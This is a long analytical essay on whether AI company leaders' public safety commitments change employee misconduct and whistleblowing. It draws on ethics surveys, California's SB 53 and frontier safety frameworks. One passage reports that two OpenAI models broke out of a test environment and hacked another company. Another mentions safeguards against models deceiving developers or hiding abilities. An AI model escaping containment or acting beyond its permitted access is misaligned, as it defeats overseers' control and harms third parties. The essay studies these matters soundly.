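# Whether leaders' public commitments change conduct and reporting inside AI organisations

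## What is being claimed, and how would anyone measure it?

The leaders of AI companies often talk about safety in interviews, publish policies on how they will test their models, and sign pledges with competitors and governments. An old idea in business ethics is that what senior people say about right and wrong affects how everyone below them behaves. If this applies to AI companies, then when a chief executive publicly commits the company to safety, staff should take fewer shortcuts on safety and be more willing to report the ones they see. Some people think public commitments do have this effect. Others think they are public relations for outsiders and change nothing inside the company. Still others think they have an effect only when the leader's actions back them up.

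An engineer at an AI company might hear her chief executive say on stage that safety comes first, then find out a week before a launch that her team skipped a test the company's own policy requires. She can tell her manager, write to a hotline, go to the board or a regulator, or keep quiet. She can't tell from the speech whether anyone would act on her report, or whether she would lose her next promotion for making it. At that point, the speech can help only by changing what she believes about such things, which is how models of belief-updating treat it. It could also have helped earlier, by getting her team lead to run the test.

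The two outcomes to look for are less misconduct and more reporting by the people who see it. Misconduct means conduct that breaks the law, company policy or the company's stated commitments. Internal reporting means telling a manager, a hotline, a compliance office or the board about suspected misconduct or danger. Whistleblowing includes internal reporting and also telling someone outside the company who can act, such as a regulator. Either outcome can occur without the other. For example, if a chief executive makes a show of firing people over skipped tests, staff may skip fewer tests but also report fewer problems.

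### What leaders say, and who is listening

Much of what leaders say is ethics talk, meaning general statements that ethics or safety matters, without a promise that anyone could check. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had helped to draft OpenAI's safety policy and had recently resigned, criticised the company's culture in an essay. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was "making sure our models don't become more capable than we can safely manage", according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. That statement contains no threshold, date or test, so an employee could hardly show that the company had broken it. The spokesperson added that OpenAI pauses training when it needs to slow down, which is closer to a checkable claim but doesn't define when slowing down is necessary.

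A specific promise has a trigger and an action, and it is hard to check whether the promise was kept if it is unclear whether the trigger was met. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, usually make such promises in safety frameworks. These published documents say which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In OpenAI's, the Preparedness Framework, the company promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the "Critical" level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted several experts who thought the models had reached the Critical level. One of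 them, the founder of a watchdog group named the Midas Project, acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute. The threshold refers to previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack qualified. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about this.

Companies also sign pledges together. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* mentions a 2026 White House document in which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to "self-police". A joint pledge probably puts each signatory at less of a competitive disadvantage than a promise made alone, since its rivals have promised the same, so an employee learns less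 from it about her own chief executive.

A public commitment is a statement to outsiders that a leader or company will act, or refrain from acting, in a stated way. Specific promises and signed pledges qualify, but talk about ethics does not. An engineer can check a promise by comparing the written policy with the launch record, but if there is only ethics talk, all she has is a sense that something is off.

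A chief executive's public commitments may also be meant for regulators, investors, customers or potential recruits. Regulators listen to these statements. In August 2026, OpenAI publicly asked California to add rules to its AI safety law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Regulators can also punish companies for what they say. That law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so remarks on safety are now partly a legal matter. Investors want to know whether an accident could ruin the company. Customers want a product that will not embarrass them, and some are governments with a duty to check what they buy. Killingsworth (2012) argues in *Modeling the Message*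 that employees see a company as more worthy of their commitment when it publicly aligns itself with values they already hold, and the same should apply to people deciding whether to join.

A statement can therefore have its intended effect on the legislature without changing anything for the engineer. This would not show that the leader was lying.

Researchers use several terms to describe what leaders say and do and how staff perceive it. Tone at the top is the attitude to ethics that employees infer from senior leaders' words and actions. Ethical leadership is a leader's conduct, communication and discipline on ethics, usually measured by subordinates' ratings. Behavioural integrity is the fit that employees perceive between a leader's words and deeds. Killingsworth, a compliance lawyer, argues that employees judge the credibility of management's words mainly by watching what it does in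 a handful of critical areas. Decoupling means that a formal policy or pledge exists but daily practice does not follow it. A costly signal is an act that is evidence of sincerity because an insincere leader would lose too much by imitating it. Holding back a finished model while competitors sell theirs would be a costly signal, but giving a speech would not.

### What counts as misconduct in AI work

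In most businesses, people broadly agree on what counts as wrongdoing. Bribing an official is misconduct anywhere, and the *Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) from ECI, a US body for ethics and compliance professionals, could measure misconduct with an index of 26 specific types. AI development has no agreed list of this kind. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following the protocol in its own safety policy. The release may clearly pose a risk and violate company policy without breaking any existing law.

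SB 53 closed part of this gap when it took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to comply with their own published frameworks, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The term covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Nolan still described OpenAI's framework as voluntary in July, but only its contents are voluntary now that the law requires the company to follow it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the law's major success as widening the range of matters that employees can report to the authorities. It adds that in late January 2026 OpenAI was the only company publicly known to qualify as a large frontier developer.

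Loose wording can undo much of this, as an early dispute under the law showed. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* describes it as the first model the company treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity, as a precaution and without definitive evidence. The Midas Project claimed that the framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving its makers or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently over long periods. OpenAI judged from indirect tests that this model could not, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure the ability.

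An engineer who read the framework as the Midas Project did would say there was misconduct on that launch. Her manager, who saw the same events, would say there was none and could cite the company's official reading.

SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers that break no rule, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger". The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain types. The Institute for Law & AI worries that this threshold is so high and so hard to calculate that it will deter people from reporting. It points out that, as the law is worded, a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough. The law covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents",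 and it is unclear whether that means a small safety team or much of the company.

Experts disagree about the danger of AI, so an employee cannot rely on them to judge it. Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’* quotes Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, who believes there is about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone. It also reports that Anthropic put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, and that critics call such figures unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia has dismissed the concerns of Anthropic's chief executive as a "distraction". Two colleagues with the same facts could therefore reasonably disagree about whether there is anything to report.

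Under the definition above, an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law, policy or commitment is counted as reporting, but the conduct behind the danger is not counted as misconduct. Breaking a stated commitment is counted as misconduct, so a company that promises more has more commitments it could break, and its figures may worsen for that reason alone. A company can also improve its figures by promising less, which SB 53 permits if the company publishes the changed framework and a justification within 30 days.

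### Why a count of reports misleads

The obvious measure is the number of reports received. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 staff observe misconduct in one year and half of them report it, giving 100 reports. The chief executive then makes a public commitment, and the next year 150 staff observe misconduct and 70% of them report it, giving 105 reports.

Both outcomes improved a good deal. A quarter fewer people saw misconduct, and the reporting rate, the share of people who observed misconduct and then reported it, went up by twenty percentage points. The number who saw something and kept quiet fell from 100 to 45. The count of reports barely moved, because it multiplies the number of observers by the reporting rate, and one fell as the other rose. Very different years can produce the same 105:

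| Situation | Staff who observe misconduct | Reporting rate | Reports | Observers who stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the commitment | 200 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| Less misconduct, more reporting | 150 | 70% | 105 | 45 |
| More misconduct, same reporting rate | 210 | 50% | 105 | 105 |
| More misconduct, less reporting | 300 | 35% | 105 | 195 |

Real figures can be confusing in this way too. In ECI's survey, the share of employees who had observed misconduct in the past year rose to 65%, from a previous high of 60%, while the reporting rate rose four points to 72%. The earlier figures cover fewer countries, so the comparison is rough. A company with the same changes would have received more reports, partly because more employees saw misconduct and partly because those who saw it were more likely to report it.

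The first official figures on AI companies will have the same problem. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised, aggregated information each year on the employee reports the office has reviewed under SB 53. Without an estimate of how many employees saw something reportable, a rise in reports could be read either way. A low number will not be reassuring either, because compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory. Bommasani and colleagues note evidence of this, for example in the reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines.

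Surveys can supply the missing numbers, but their results differ widely. The Star's *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported* (2024) describes a survey of over 12,000 employees in 16 countries, in which 25% had been aware of misconduct or illegal activity in the past year, compared with ECI's 65%. Part of the gap may come from ECI's index, since a long list of specific acts could remind people of incidents that a general question would miss. Reporting rates vary as much, from 72% in ECI's survey to about half in *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025) by Ethisphere, which sells compliance services, and 40% in Wetherell and Pendell's *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior*, a Gallup analysis. The level in any one survey therefore means little. Differences between groups who answered the same question, and changes in the answers over time, are more informative.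 Even then, surveys count only the misconduct people noticed, so a fall could mean that misconduct was better hidden.

### The kinds of evidence

Employee surveys are the largest body of evidence. ECI's survey had 75,495 respondents in 42 countries. Surveys can show whether people who think well of their leaders also see less misconduct and report more of it. They are poor at showing why, because the same person usually rates the leader and recalls the misconduct, and a bad week can affect both answers. Misconduct can also prompt leaders to talk about ethics. In ECI's *Setting the Tone for Ethical Behavior at the Top* (2024), 55% of employees agreed that top management talks about ethics only when something goes wrong. In companies like that, ethics talk would coincide with more misconduct even if it did some good. Questions about what employees would do in future provide even weaker evidence.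 Nine in ten employees told Gallup that they would report unethical behaviour, more than twice the share who do.

Experiments test whether a leader's message causes a change in conduct by assigning the message at random. In one that Killingsworth describes, business students playing managers read one of two versions of a memo from the chief executive and later filed an insurance claim, which they could inflate. Any average difference between the groups beyond chance must come from the memo. But students with an invented employer don't depend on it for income, hold no share options in it, and haven't had years to see whether its chief executive means what the memo says.

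Studies of published statements compare what companies put in writing, and some also compare it with how the companies then behave. Those that look only at the documents cannot detect decoupling. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Microsoft 75% for a "strong speak-up culture", quoting as evidence a passage from Microsoft's own framework that says employees can report concerns anonymously and with protection from retaliation. The passage is evidence of a channel, and perhaps of good intentions, but it doesn't show whether anybody uses the channel.

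Testimony from people who were there is often the only evidence available about AI companies. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that in at least 90% of its cases the whistleblower was an employee of the organisation at fault. Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches at OpenAI, and no survey would have captured what he knows. Several current and former employees of frontier companies also signed the "Right to Warn" letter of 2024. But the people who speak out are a self-selected group. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists reasons why staff may censor themselves even in front of an outside reviewer, including confidentiality agreements and the fact that everyone gains when the model ships and the company's value rises. Robinson went public after he resigned. Colleagues who think the culture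 is fine have little reason to write an essay about it, and colleagues who agree with him may stay silent to keep their jobs.

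## How could a leader's words change what employees do?

The engineer whose team skipped a test may never have met her chief executive. Researchers have proposed several ways his speech could still affect her, or could have affected her team lead before the launch. These differ in whether employees need to believe the leader and in how fast their conduct should change, so researchers could in principle use evidence to distinguish them.

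### Copying leaders and counting on colleagues

*Ethical leadership* (Brown, Treviño and Harrison, 2005) starts from social learning theory, the idea that people learn how to behave by watching others and seeing what happens to them. Employees watch leaders because leaders have succeeded and control pay and promotion. In this account, talk has the modest role of directing attention. Employees hear many messages at work, often about the bottom line, and may not notice a leader who does the right thing without talking about ethics. Once they are paying attention, they learn things a speech couldn't teach them by seeing whom the leader rewards and disciplines, as when an engineer sees a colleague promoted after holding up a launch.

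Brown and colleagues expect some staff to be cynical about ethical pronouncements, so a leader first has to earn credibility by being honest and treating people fairly. They similarly argue that employees who risk reprisal by bringing bad news will accept that risk more readily if they trust their manager to listen. To test this, they surveyed 183 work groups at an American financial services firm. Some members of each group rated their supervisor's ethical leadership, and others said whether people in the group felt able to raise problems and deliver bad news. Because different people answered the two questions, one person's mood could not affect both answers.

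The correlation was 0.17, so the ratings accounted for about 3% of the variation between groups. An older measure of inspirational leadership, which also touches on ethics, had a similar correlation of 0.19. The ratings were of direct supervisors, whom staff see every day. A chief executive speaking on a stage is a more distant role model and may have no say in an engineer's next promotion.

If staff mainly copy their leader, they should respond to the leader's visible conduct even when the leader says nothing in public, and a speech should have little effect unless rewards or discipline back it up.

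A public statement also lets employees know what their colleagues have heard. Suppose the engineer and four colleagues all dislike skipping the test, but each would object only if she expected the others to support her. If the chief executive emailed each of them privately to say that tests come first, none of them would know whether the others had received the same email. If he said it at an all-staff meeting, each would know that the others had heard it, and that they knew she had heard it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge. Even if the engineer doubts that the chief executive meant it, she can now say in a meeting that the company promised not to skip tests, and expect everyone in the room to recognise the promise.

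Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2021), in *Talk-action Dynamics*, make a related argument about corporate social responsibility, meaning voluntary company commitments on matters such as pollution and human rights. They say that talk of this kind creates "collective expectations" that the company will act, and that an audience may treat even a vague statement as a promise. They add that leaders like vagueness because it lets different audiences read different things into the same words and lets leaders say later that they kept their word.

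This route should be weaker when the leader's statement is vague, though. If the engineer took "safety first" to mean that nothing launches without the test, and her manager took it to mean that nobody should be reckless, they heard the same speech but do not share an expectation. A statement should also work better when it is made in front of everyone than when it is sent to each person separately. Both effects should hold among employees who doubt the leader as well as among those who trust him.

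### Promises that bind the people who make them

Companies often claim standards that their practices don't yet meet. Christensen and his co-authors call this aspirational talk, though most people would call it hypocrisy. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), they argued that a gap between words and action isn't necessarily bad, because it can stimulate improvement. Once a leader has described the company as careful, people can compare that description with what the company does. The leader then has to explain any difference, and may eventually find it easier to close the gap than to keep explaining it.

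The argument draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some utterances are themselves acts. A priest marries a couple by pronouncing them married. A promise is also an act, since it commits the speaker, but somebody still has to carry it out. Christensen and colleagues contrast "We will be CO2 neutral by 2030", which is plainly a promise, with the oil company BP's slogan "Beyond Petroleum", which committed it to nothing in particular. People held BP to the slogan anyway, spoofing it and putting more pressure on the company to phase out fossil fuels.

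*Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2012) follows one such case over several years. In June 2003 ten banks launched the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for managing the social and environmental risks of large projects such as dams and mines. Campaigners had been attacking four of the banks over the projects they financed. One campaigner said a bank only had to issue a press release to sign up, and a bank employee described how banks relabelled loans as "corporate finance" so that the standard would not apply. By September 2011 the standard had 70 signatories.

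Haack and colleagues carried out 42 interviews and analysed more than 750 documents from 2003 to 2010. At first the banks talked mostly about how many of them had signed, and campaigners replied that little had changed. From about 2007 the banks increasingly used the campaigners' own language, and promised training, internal procedures and public reporting. One campaigner said the banks usually resist a proposal, then come back some years later with a much weaker version. The phrase "moral entrapment" in the study's title aptly describes the idea that a company which has claimed to be good finds it hard to refuse when critics ask for proof.

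This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because much of what changed in the documents was more talk, including promises that didn't make clear how the banks would keep them. Haack and colleagues call their evidence tentative and say they cannot tell whether the criticism caused the shift. Studies of decoupling address the harder question of how often companies make promises without acting on them.

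If promises bind the people who make them, an insincere leader's promise should work almost as well as a sincere one's, as long as somebody keeps asking about it. For the banks, that was BankTrack, a network of 36 campaign groups that existed to monitor them. Change should also come slowly and be greatest where the promise is specific enough for outsiders to check. An engineer at an AI company would notice the change as a bigger testing budget or a later launch date, even if her opinion of the chief executive stayed the same.

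### Who joins and who stays

A leader's words could also improve conduct by changing who works at the company, even if no individual behaves differently. Some of the people Haack and colleagues interviewed described the Equator Principles as a Trojan horse. Banks that had signed needed specialists to apply the standard, who then pushed for more than the banks had intended. Some worked with outside campaigners against colleagues who cared mainly about profit. An AI company that promises to test its models must likewise employ people to test them, and people who choose that job probably care about the results.

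Contreras, Dey and Hill (2020), in *“Tone at the Top” and the Communication of Corporate Values*, suggest that a chief executive may shape subordinates' values or simply choose subordinates who already share his own. It would be hard to distinguish the two with a survey comparing companies, because in either case the leader would talk about ethics and the staff would behave well.

Selection should make new recruits behave differently from veterans, while any one person behaves much the same before and after the speech. A broken promise can reverse this effect, since the employees who joined because of the promise have the most reason to leave, and the company then loses the people who were most likely to report problems.

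### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that a speaker loses nothing by making, whether or not they are true. Contreras and colleagues write that all firms "say the right sorts of things". In July 2000 Kenneth Lay, chairman of the energy company Enron, wrote to all employees about the company's code of ethics, which listed its values as respect, integrity, communication and excellence. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the following year.

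Contreras and colleagues suspect that leaders in such companies also send messages that cancel the official one. For many years, Wells Fargo's annual reports prominently featured photographs of customers who each had ten or more of the bank's products. An employee could easily conclude that selling more products was what management really wanted. Contreras and colleagues offer this as a theory but admit that it would be hard to test, because lawyers and publicists clean up most of what leaders say before anyone outside sees it. Killingsworth similarly argues that a large bonus for reaching a target may lead staff to think that only the target matters, not how they reach it.

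A public statement that leaders can make at little risk should barely change the engineer's mind. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the company's leaders are sincere, meaning that they would back her if she reported the skipped test. Suppose also that 90% of sincere leaders would say in public that safety comes first, and that 80% of insincere leaders would too, because they risk almost nothing by saying it. Out of 100 sincere and 100 insincere leaders, 170 would make the statement, and 90 of those would be sincere. Hearing it should therefore raise her estimate from 50% to about 53%.

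When a leader delays a profitable launch to finish the tests, employees have more reason to think the leader is sincere. Suppose an employee initially thinks a leader is as likely to be sincere as not, and that 60% of sincere leaders would delay the launch but only 10% of insincere ones. Out of 100 leaders of each kind, 60 sincere and 10 insincere leaders would delay, so seeing a delay raises her estimate that the leader is sincere from 50% to about 86%.

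Whether the statement or the delay is enough to make reporting worthwhile depends on what she stands to lose. Suppose the leaders will retaliate if they don't back her, and that retaliation would harm her four times as much as a successful report would benefit her. Reporting is then worthwhile only if success is more than four times as likely as retaliation, which means she must put the chance of success above 80%. Only the delay raises her estimate that far.

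| What the engineer observes (starting from 50%) | Sincere leaders who would do this | Insincere leaders who would do this | Her estimate afterwards | Above 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader says safety comes first | 90% | 80% | 53% | No |
| The leader says nothing about safety | 10% | 20% | 33% | No |
| The leader makes a dated promise that staff can check | 80% | 40% | 67% | No |
| The leader delays a profitable launch | 60% | 10% | 86% | Yes |
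| The leader launches on schedule | 40% | 90% | 31% | No |

On these numbers, an engineer learns more from a leader's silence than from a statement that safety comes first. The statement raises the engineer's confidence in the leader by three percentage points, while silence lowers it by seventeen, so even an insincere leader has good reason to speak. When nearly every leader makes the statement, the engineer learns very little from it.

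Repeating the statement gives the engineer almost no new evidence. An insincere leader who has said it in one interview will readily say it in the next, so once she has heard it, she expects either kind of leader to repeat it. Twelve statements would take her estimate past 80% if each counted as new evidence, but they all come from the same person with the same motives.

The delay in the example would be a much weaker costly signal if staff thought the model wasn't ready to sell, since an insincere leader would delay in that case too. Staff also have to hear about the delay and the reason for it, so even a leader who acts well may need to explain the decision.

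A company can make its leaders' statements more believable by giving leaders more to lose from false ones. A dated promise does this to some extent, because an insincere leader knows that people will check whether it was kept. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk should also make some leaders more careful. The company could instead reduce what the engineer stands to lose. If retaliation would hurt her only as much as a successful report would benefit her, she would need just over 50% confidence in the leader's sincerity, and even a statement that an insincere leader could easily make would be enough. Ethics talk may therefore do the most good in companies where reporting is already fairly safe.

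### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats a speech only as evidence about the leader, but a speech might also remind people of something they already believe. Killingsworth describes an experiment in which students could cheat on a maths test without risk of getting caught. Students who had first tried to list ten books they had read at school claimed seven correct answers on average. Those who had tried to list the Ten Commandments claimed four, the same as students who had no chance to cheat. The result is old and researchers have disputed it, so it is weak evidence that reminders work. It illustrates the idea because listing the commandments gave the students no information about whether anyone would punish them.

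The same is true of the chief executive's memo that business students read before filing an insurance claim. It praised the company culture and did not mention insurance. Yet students who already thought of business as inherently moral and read the version about doing "what it takes to be competitive" were much more likely to inflate their claims. Killingsworth argues that such people don't examine the ethics of something that feels like ordinary business, and that the memo made inflating a claim feel that way. The effect depended on how the students saw the decision, not on whether they thought a boss would back them.

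Leaders who talk about safety mainly in terms of penalties could weaken their staff's sense of obligation. Killingsworth cites a study of day care centres that began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness nearly doubled, apparently because parents had felt obliged to be on time and now saw lateness as something they could pay for. Staff might likewise start to ask whether skipping a test is worth the penalty.

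If leaders' words work by reminding employees of a commitment, repeating them should help. The effect should be strongest when the reminder comes just before a decision and should fade with time, so a line from the chief executive on the launch checklist might influence a launch decision more than a speech given six months earlier.

### Broken words and good reputations

In the simple calculation, a statement never does harm. An engineer's estimate drops to 31% when she sees a launch go ahead on schedule, or to 33% if she has also heard the leader say that safety comes first. Research on behavioural integrity suggests that the statement could instead do harm. Simons (2002), in *Behavioral Integrity*, paid particular attention to whether managers keep their promises and act on the values they claim to hold, and a leader can fail that test on safety only after saying something about it.

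Simons, Leroy and colleagues (2015), in *How Leader Alignment of Words and Deeds Affects Followers*, pooled earlier studies of behavioural integrity, the match between a leader's words and deeds. They found that it was more strongly linked to employees' trust and performance than moral integrity, which is a leader's consistent adherence to values that observers find acceptable. They give two reasons why matching words and deeds should matter. A leader who does what he says is predictable, so staff are more willing to depend on him where they cannot monitor him. He also makes it clear what he wants, so staff waste less effort guessing. Small things count too, such as whether he starts meetings on time.

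The engineer is in this position of dependence when she files a report, so the theory ought to apply to her. But the pooled studies measured trust, commitment and performance, not misconduct or reporting. A leader can also have high behavioural integrity whatever his values are. If a chief executive says that shipping first is all that counts, and then always ships first, his words match his actions. His staff would know what he wanted, and might skip more tests.

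The hypocrisy account predicts that, after the same skipped test, staff will report less if the chief executive had promised to run it than if he had promised nothing. The theory of aspirational talk predicts nearly the opposite, because people use the broken promise to demand change. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) tries to reconcile the two. It accepts that aspirational talk attracts scrutiny from members of the organisation, but argues that if leaders keep persuading themselves with the same rhetoric, the tension leads staff to disengage. Christensen and colleagues similarly think that people tolerate a gap between talk and action for a while before some become impatient or disillusioned.

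Which of these happens probably depends on how the company treats people who point out the gap. If the engineer quotes the promise in a meeting and the team runs the test, the promise has done some good, even if the chief executive never meant it. But she and everyone else in the meeting will learn not to quote it if doing so gets her a reputation for being difficult.

Moral licensing can do harm even when nobody has broken a promise. In theory, people who have done something good, or who think of themselves as good, feel entitled to a lapse. Ethics Unwrapped's *Do You Walk the Talk*, a teaching page from the University of Texas, applies the related idea of moral credentialing to companies and urges readers to watch both their employer and themselves. The engineer's team lead might sincerely believe the speech and still skip a test, reasoning that he works for the careful company, his team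 has run dozens of tests this year, and skipping one doesn't make him reckless.

Hypocrisy and licensing could lead to the same number of skipped tests, but the cynics should be the ones skipping them if the problem is hypocrisy, and the believers if it is licensing. Researchers have looked for licensing among hired workers in a field experiment on corporate social responsibility, though an employer's good works differ from a leader's promise. A promise about the future presumably gives staff less to feel proud of than a speech praising them for how safe they already are.

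## Do employees who hear leaders talk about ethics see less misconduct and report more?

Employees who think well of their leaders' ethics tend to say they see less misconduct, and in most surveys they also say they report more of it. *Managing Ethics and Legal Compliance* (Treviño, Weaver, Gibson and Toffler, 1999), one of the largest early studies, surveyed more than 10,000 randomly selected employees at six large American companies. The researchers measured misconduct by asking how often in the past year employees had observed each of 32 acts, such as lying to customers or padding an expense account. They measured reporting by asking whether employees agreed that someone who knew a co-worker was behaving unethically would tell management. They also measured five other outcomes, including how comfortable staff were with giving managers bad news and whether they asked for advice on ethical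 problems.

The researchers also asked employees what they thought their company's ethics programme was for, and *Regulating for ethical culture* (Treviño, Haidt and Filabi, 2017) summarises the results. Programmes that employees saw as promoting shared values did best on all seven outcomes. Programmes that they saw as meant to catch and punish rule-breakers, or to maintain good relations with customers, suppliers and the community, also helped, but less. When employees thought the programme existed to protect top management from blame, they observed more misconduct, were less aware of ethical issues and were less likely to ask for advice.

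The belief that went with more misconduct was that the ethics programme protected the bosses. If public commitments work the same way, it may not matter much that a company makes them partly to please outsiders. An engineer at an AI company could see its safety framework as a way to reassure customers, or as a document for executives to point to after an accident, and only the second view resembles that belief. But the survey asked about ethics programmes, not pledges, and misconduct may have caused the belief. An employee who has watched a senior manager get away with something has good reason to think the programme protects senior managers.

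The survey also covered nine features of company culture, including executives' commitment to ethics, fair treatment of employees and open discussion of ethical issues. All nine were associated with better results on all seven outcomes, and Killingsworth notes that they mattered more than the type of programme. Fair treatment was most closely linked to employees' commitment to the company and their willingness to deliver bad news. This makes sense, because employees who deliver bad news depend on the company to treat them fairly afterwards.

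*Compliance and values oriented ethics programs* (1999), a second survey, was done at one large financial services company. It links promoting values to seven outcomes and enforcing rules to four. Employees' willingness to report misconduct depended on the combination of the two. A chief executive who talks about values may therefore get little extra reporting if employees don't expect the company to discipline anyone.

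Both surveys measured willingness to report, which is a poor predictor of whether people do report. Their questions about leaders covered commitment in general, which a leader can show without saying much.

### Reporting rates when leaders talk about ethics

In a 2009 survey, the Ethics Resource Center, now the research arm of ECI, asked American workers whether top management "talks about importance of workplace ethics and doing the right thing". Among employees who had observed misconduct, 66% of those who agreed said they had reported it, compared with 52% of those who disagreed (*Blowing the Whistle on Workplace Misconduct*, 2010).

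These employees described what they had done, so the figures are better evidence than opinions about what a colleague would do. A difference of 14 percentage points would also matter in practice. If 200 people at a company saw misconduct, 28 more of them would report it.

But the same survey found similar differences for many other questions, including some that have little to do with ethics:

| What the employee was asked about | Reporting rate, those who disagreed | Reporting rate, those who agreed | Difference in points |
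|---|---|---|---|
| Top management talks about ethics | 52% | 66% | 14 |
| Top management sets a good example | 52% | 69% | 17 |
| Top management keeps its promises | 55% | 70% | 15 |
| Top management gives satisfactory information about the company | 55% | 69% | 14 |
| Supervisor gives positive feedback for ethical behaviour | 50% | 68% | 18 |
| Co-workers talk about ethics | 52% | 66% | 14 |
| The most senior executive's pay is appropriate | 58% | 67% | 9 |
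| The employee is optimistic about the company's future | 60% | 65% | 5 |

Employees who thought the top executive's pay was appropriate were nine points more likely to have reported misconduct. That opinion seems unlikely to make anyone report a colleague. More likely, people who feel good about their employer answer most questions about it favourably and are also readier to report. This probably also explains some of the 14-point difference for talk. The table can't show how much, but the difference for executive pay is more than half as large.

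In ECI's 2023 survey, 55% of employees agreed that top management talks about ethics only when something goes wrong, and 23% disagreed.

The survey question doesn't measure how much leaders talk about ethics. An employee at a company with frequent scandals might hear about ethics constantly and still agree with the statement, while an employee whose leaders never mention ethics has no clear way to answer. The finding is more useful as a reminder that misconduct can prompt leaders to talk about ethics, which could make such talk look ineffective in other surveys even if it had helped. Employees' general goodwill towards their company would instead make the talk look more effective than it is.

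### Separating talk from conduct

Leaders who talk about ethics may also behave better, so effects of their behaviour could be mistaken for effects of their talk. The Ethics Resource Center tried to separate the two in its 2013 survey of 6,420 American private-sector workers. It asked about 34 managerial behaviours and traits, from talking about ethics to sharing credit, then used regression to estimate how strongly each was linked to an outcome when the others stayed the same.

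The Ethics Resource Center's *Ethical Leadership* (2014) concludes that a leader's character is "far more important than deliberate and visible efforts to promote ethics". It lists behaviours by top managers that were associated with less observed misconduct, less pressure to break rules, a more candid atmosphere or more engaged staff. The list includes keeping promises, setting a good example and being willing to do the right thing even if the company loses business, but it does not include talking about ethics. Willingness to lose business is close to a costly signal, so its inclusion fits the idea that staff learn more from costly acts than from speeches.

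This is the best survey evidence that talk adds little to good conduct, but it has weaknesses. Only 600 people answered the detailed questions about management behaviour. Leaders who talk about ethics probably also tend to set a good example, which makes the two effects hard to separate by regression. Talk may also work by getting employees to notice the good example, as the scale by Brown, Treviño and Harrison, the source of the survey's leadership questions, suggests. If so, comparing only leaders who set equally good examples would hide some of the effect of talk.

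An anecdote in SHRM's *Creating an Ethical Workplace* shows how hard it is to separate the effect of leaders' words from the effect of their actions. A chief executive dismissed a valued senior colleague for viewing pornography on a work computer, then told an all-staff meeting, without giving details, that he had taken action. A human resources consultant recalled that employees seemed to trust the leaders more afterwards. Most employees would not otherwise have known about the dismissal, but the announcement would have meant little without it.

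The 2013 survey also covered eleven possible influences on employees' beliefs about top management. Employees gave most weight to personal experience of their leaders, how leaders handle crises, and company policies. Memos, emails and other internal communications were in the second tier, with pay and bonuses. The list did not include public speeches or interviews. People can misjudge what influences them, but these answers give little support to the idea that employees base their view of leaders on what leaders say.

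The Ethics Resource Center left reporting out of its list of outcomes because the link with ethical leadership "emerged from some analyses, but was unclear in others". The 14-point difference in 2009 came from a simple comparison of two groups, so it might have been smaller if researchers had accounted for other factors.

Fear of retaliation may matter more than anything leaders say. Killingsworth describes a study by the Corporate Executive Board, a research and advisory company, that narrowed 45 possible predictors of misconduct to five. The most important was fear of retaliation and discomfort with speaking up. He suspects that this fear partly reflects other problems, such as a general distrust of management.

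### What ratings of ethical leadership measure

Researchers mostly study ethical leadership with questionnaires, often the ten-question scale that Brown and his co-authors published in 2005. Treviño and colleagues report that higher scores are associated with less unethical behaviour and more willingness to take problems to management. But the scale combines conduct, talk and discipline, so a leader who talks about ethics every week could get the same score as one who rarely mentions it but disciplines people who break the rules. A link between the score and misconduct therefore doesn't show what talk contributes.

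The link between moral leadership and employee misconduct can be strong. *Paternalistic leadership and counterproductive work behavior*, a study of young Chinese employees, gives a correlation of −0.589 between moral leadership and counterproductive work behaviour, meaning conduct that harms the employer or colleagues, so differences in one account for about 35% of the variation in the other. Authoritarian leadership had an even larger correlation with this behaviour, 0.656, so the results may have as much to do with how employees feel about a domineering boss as with ethics.

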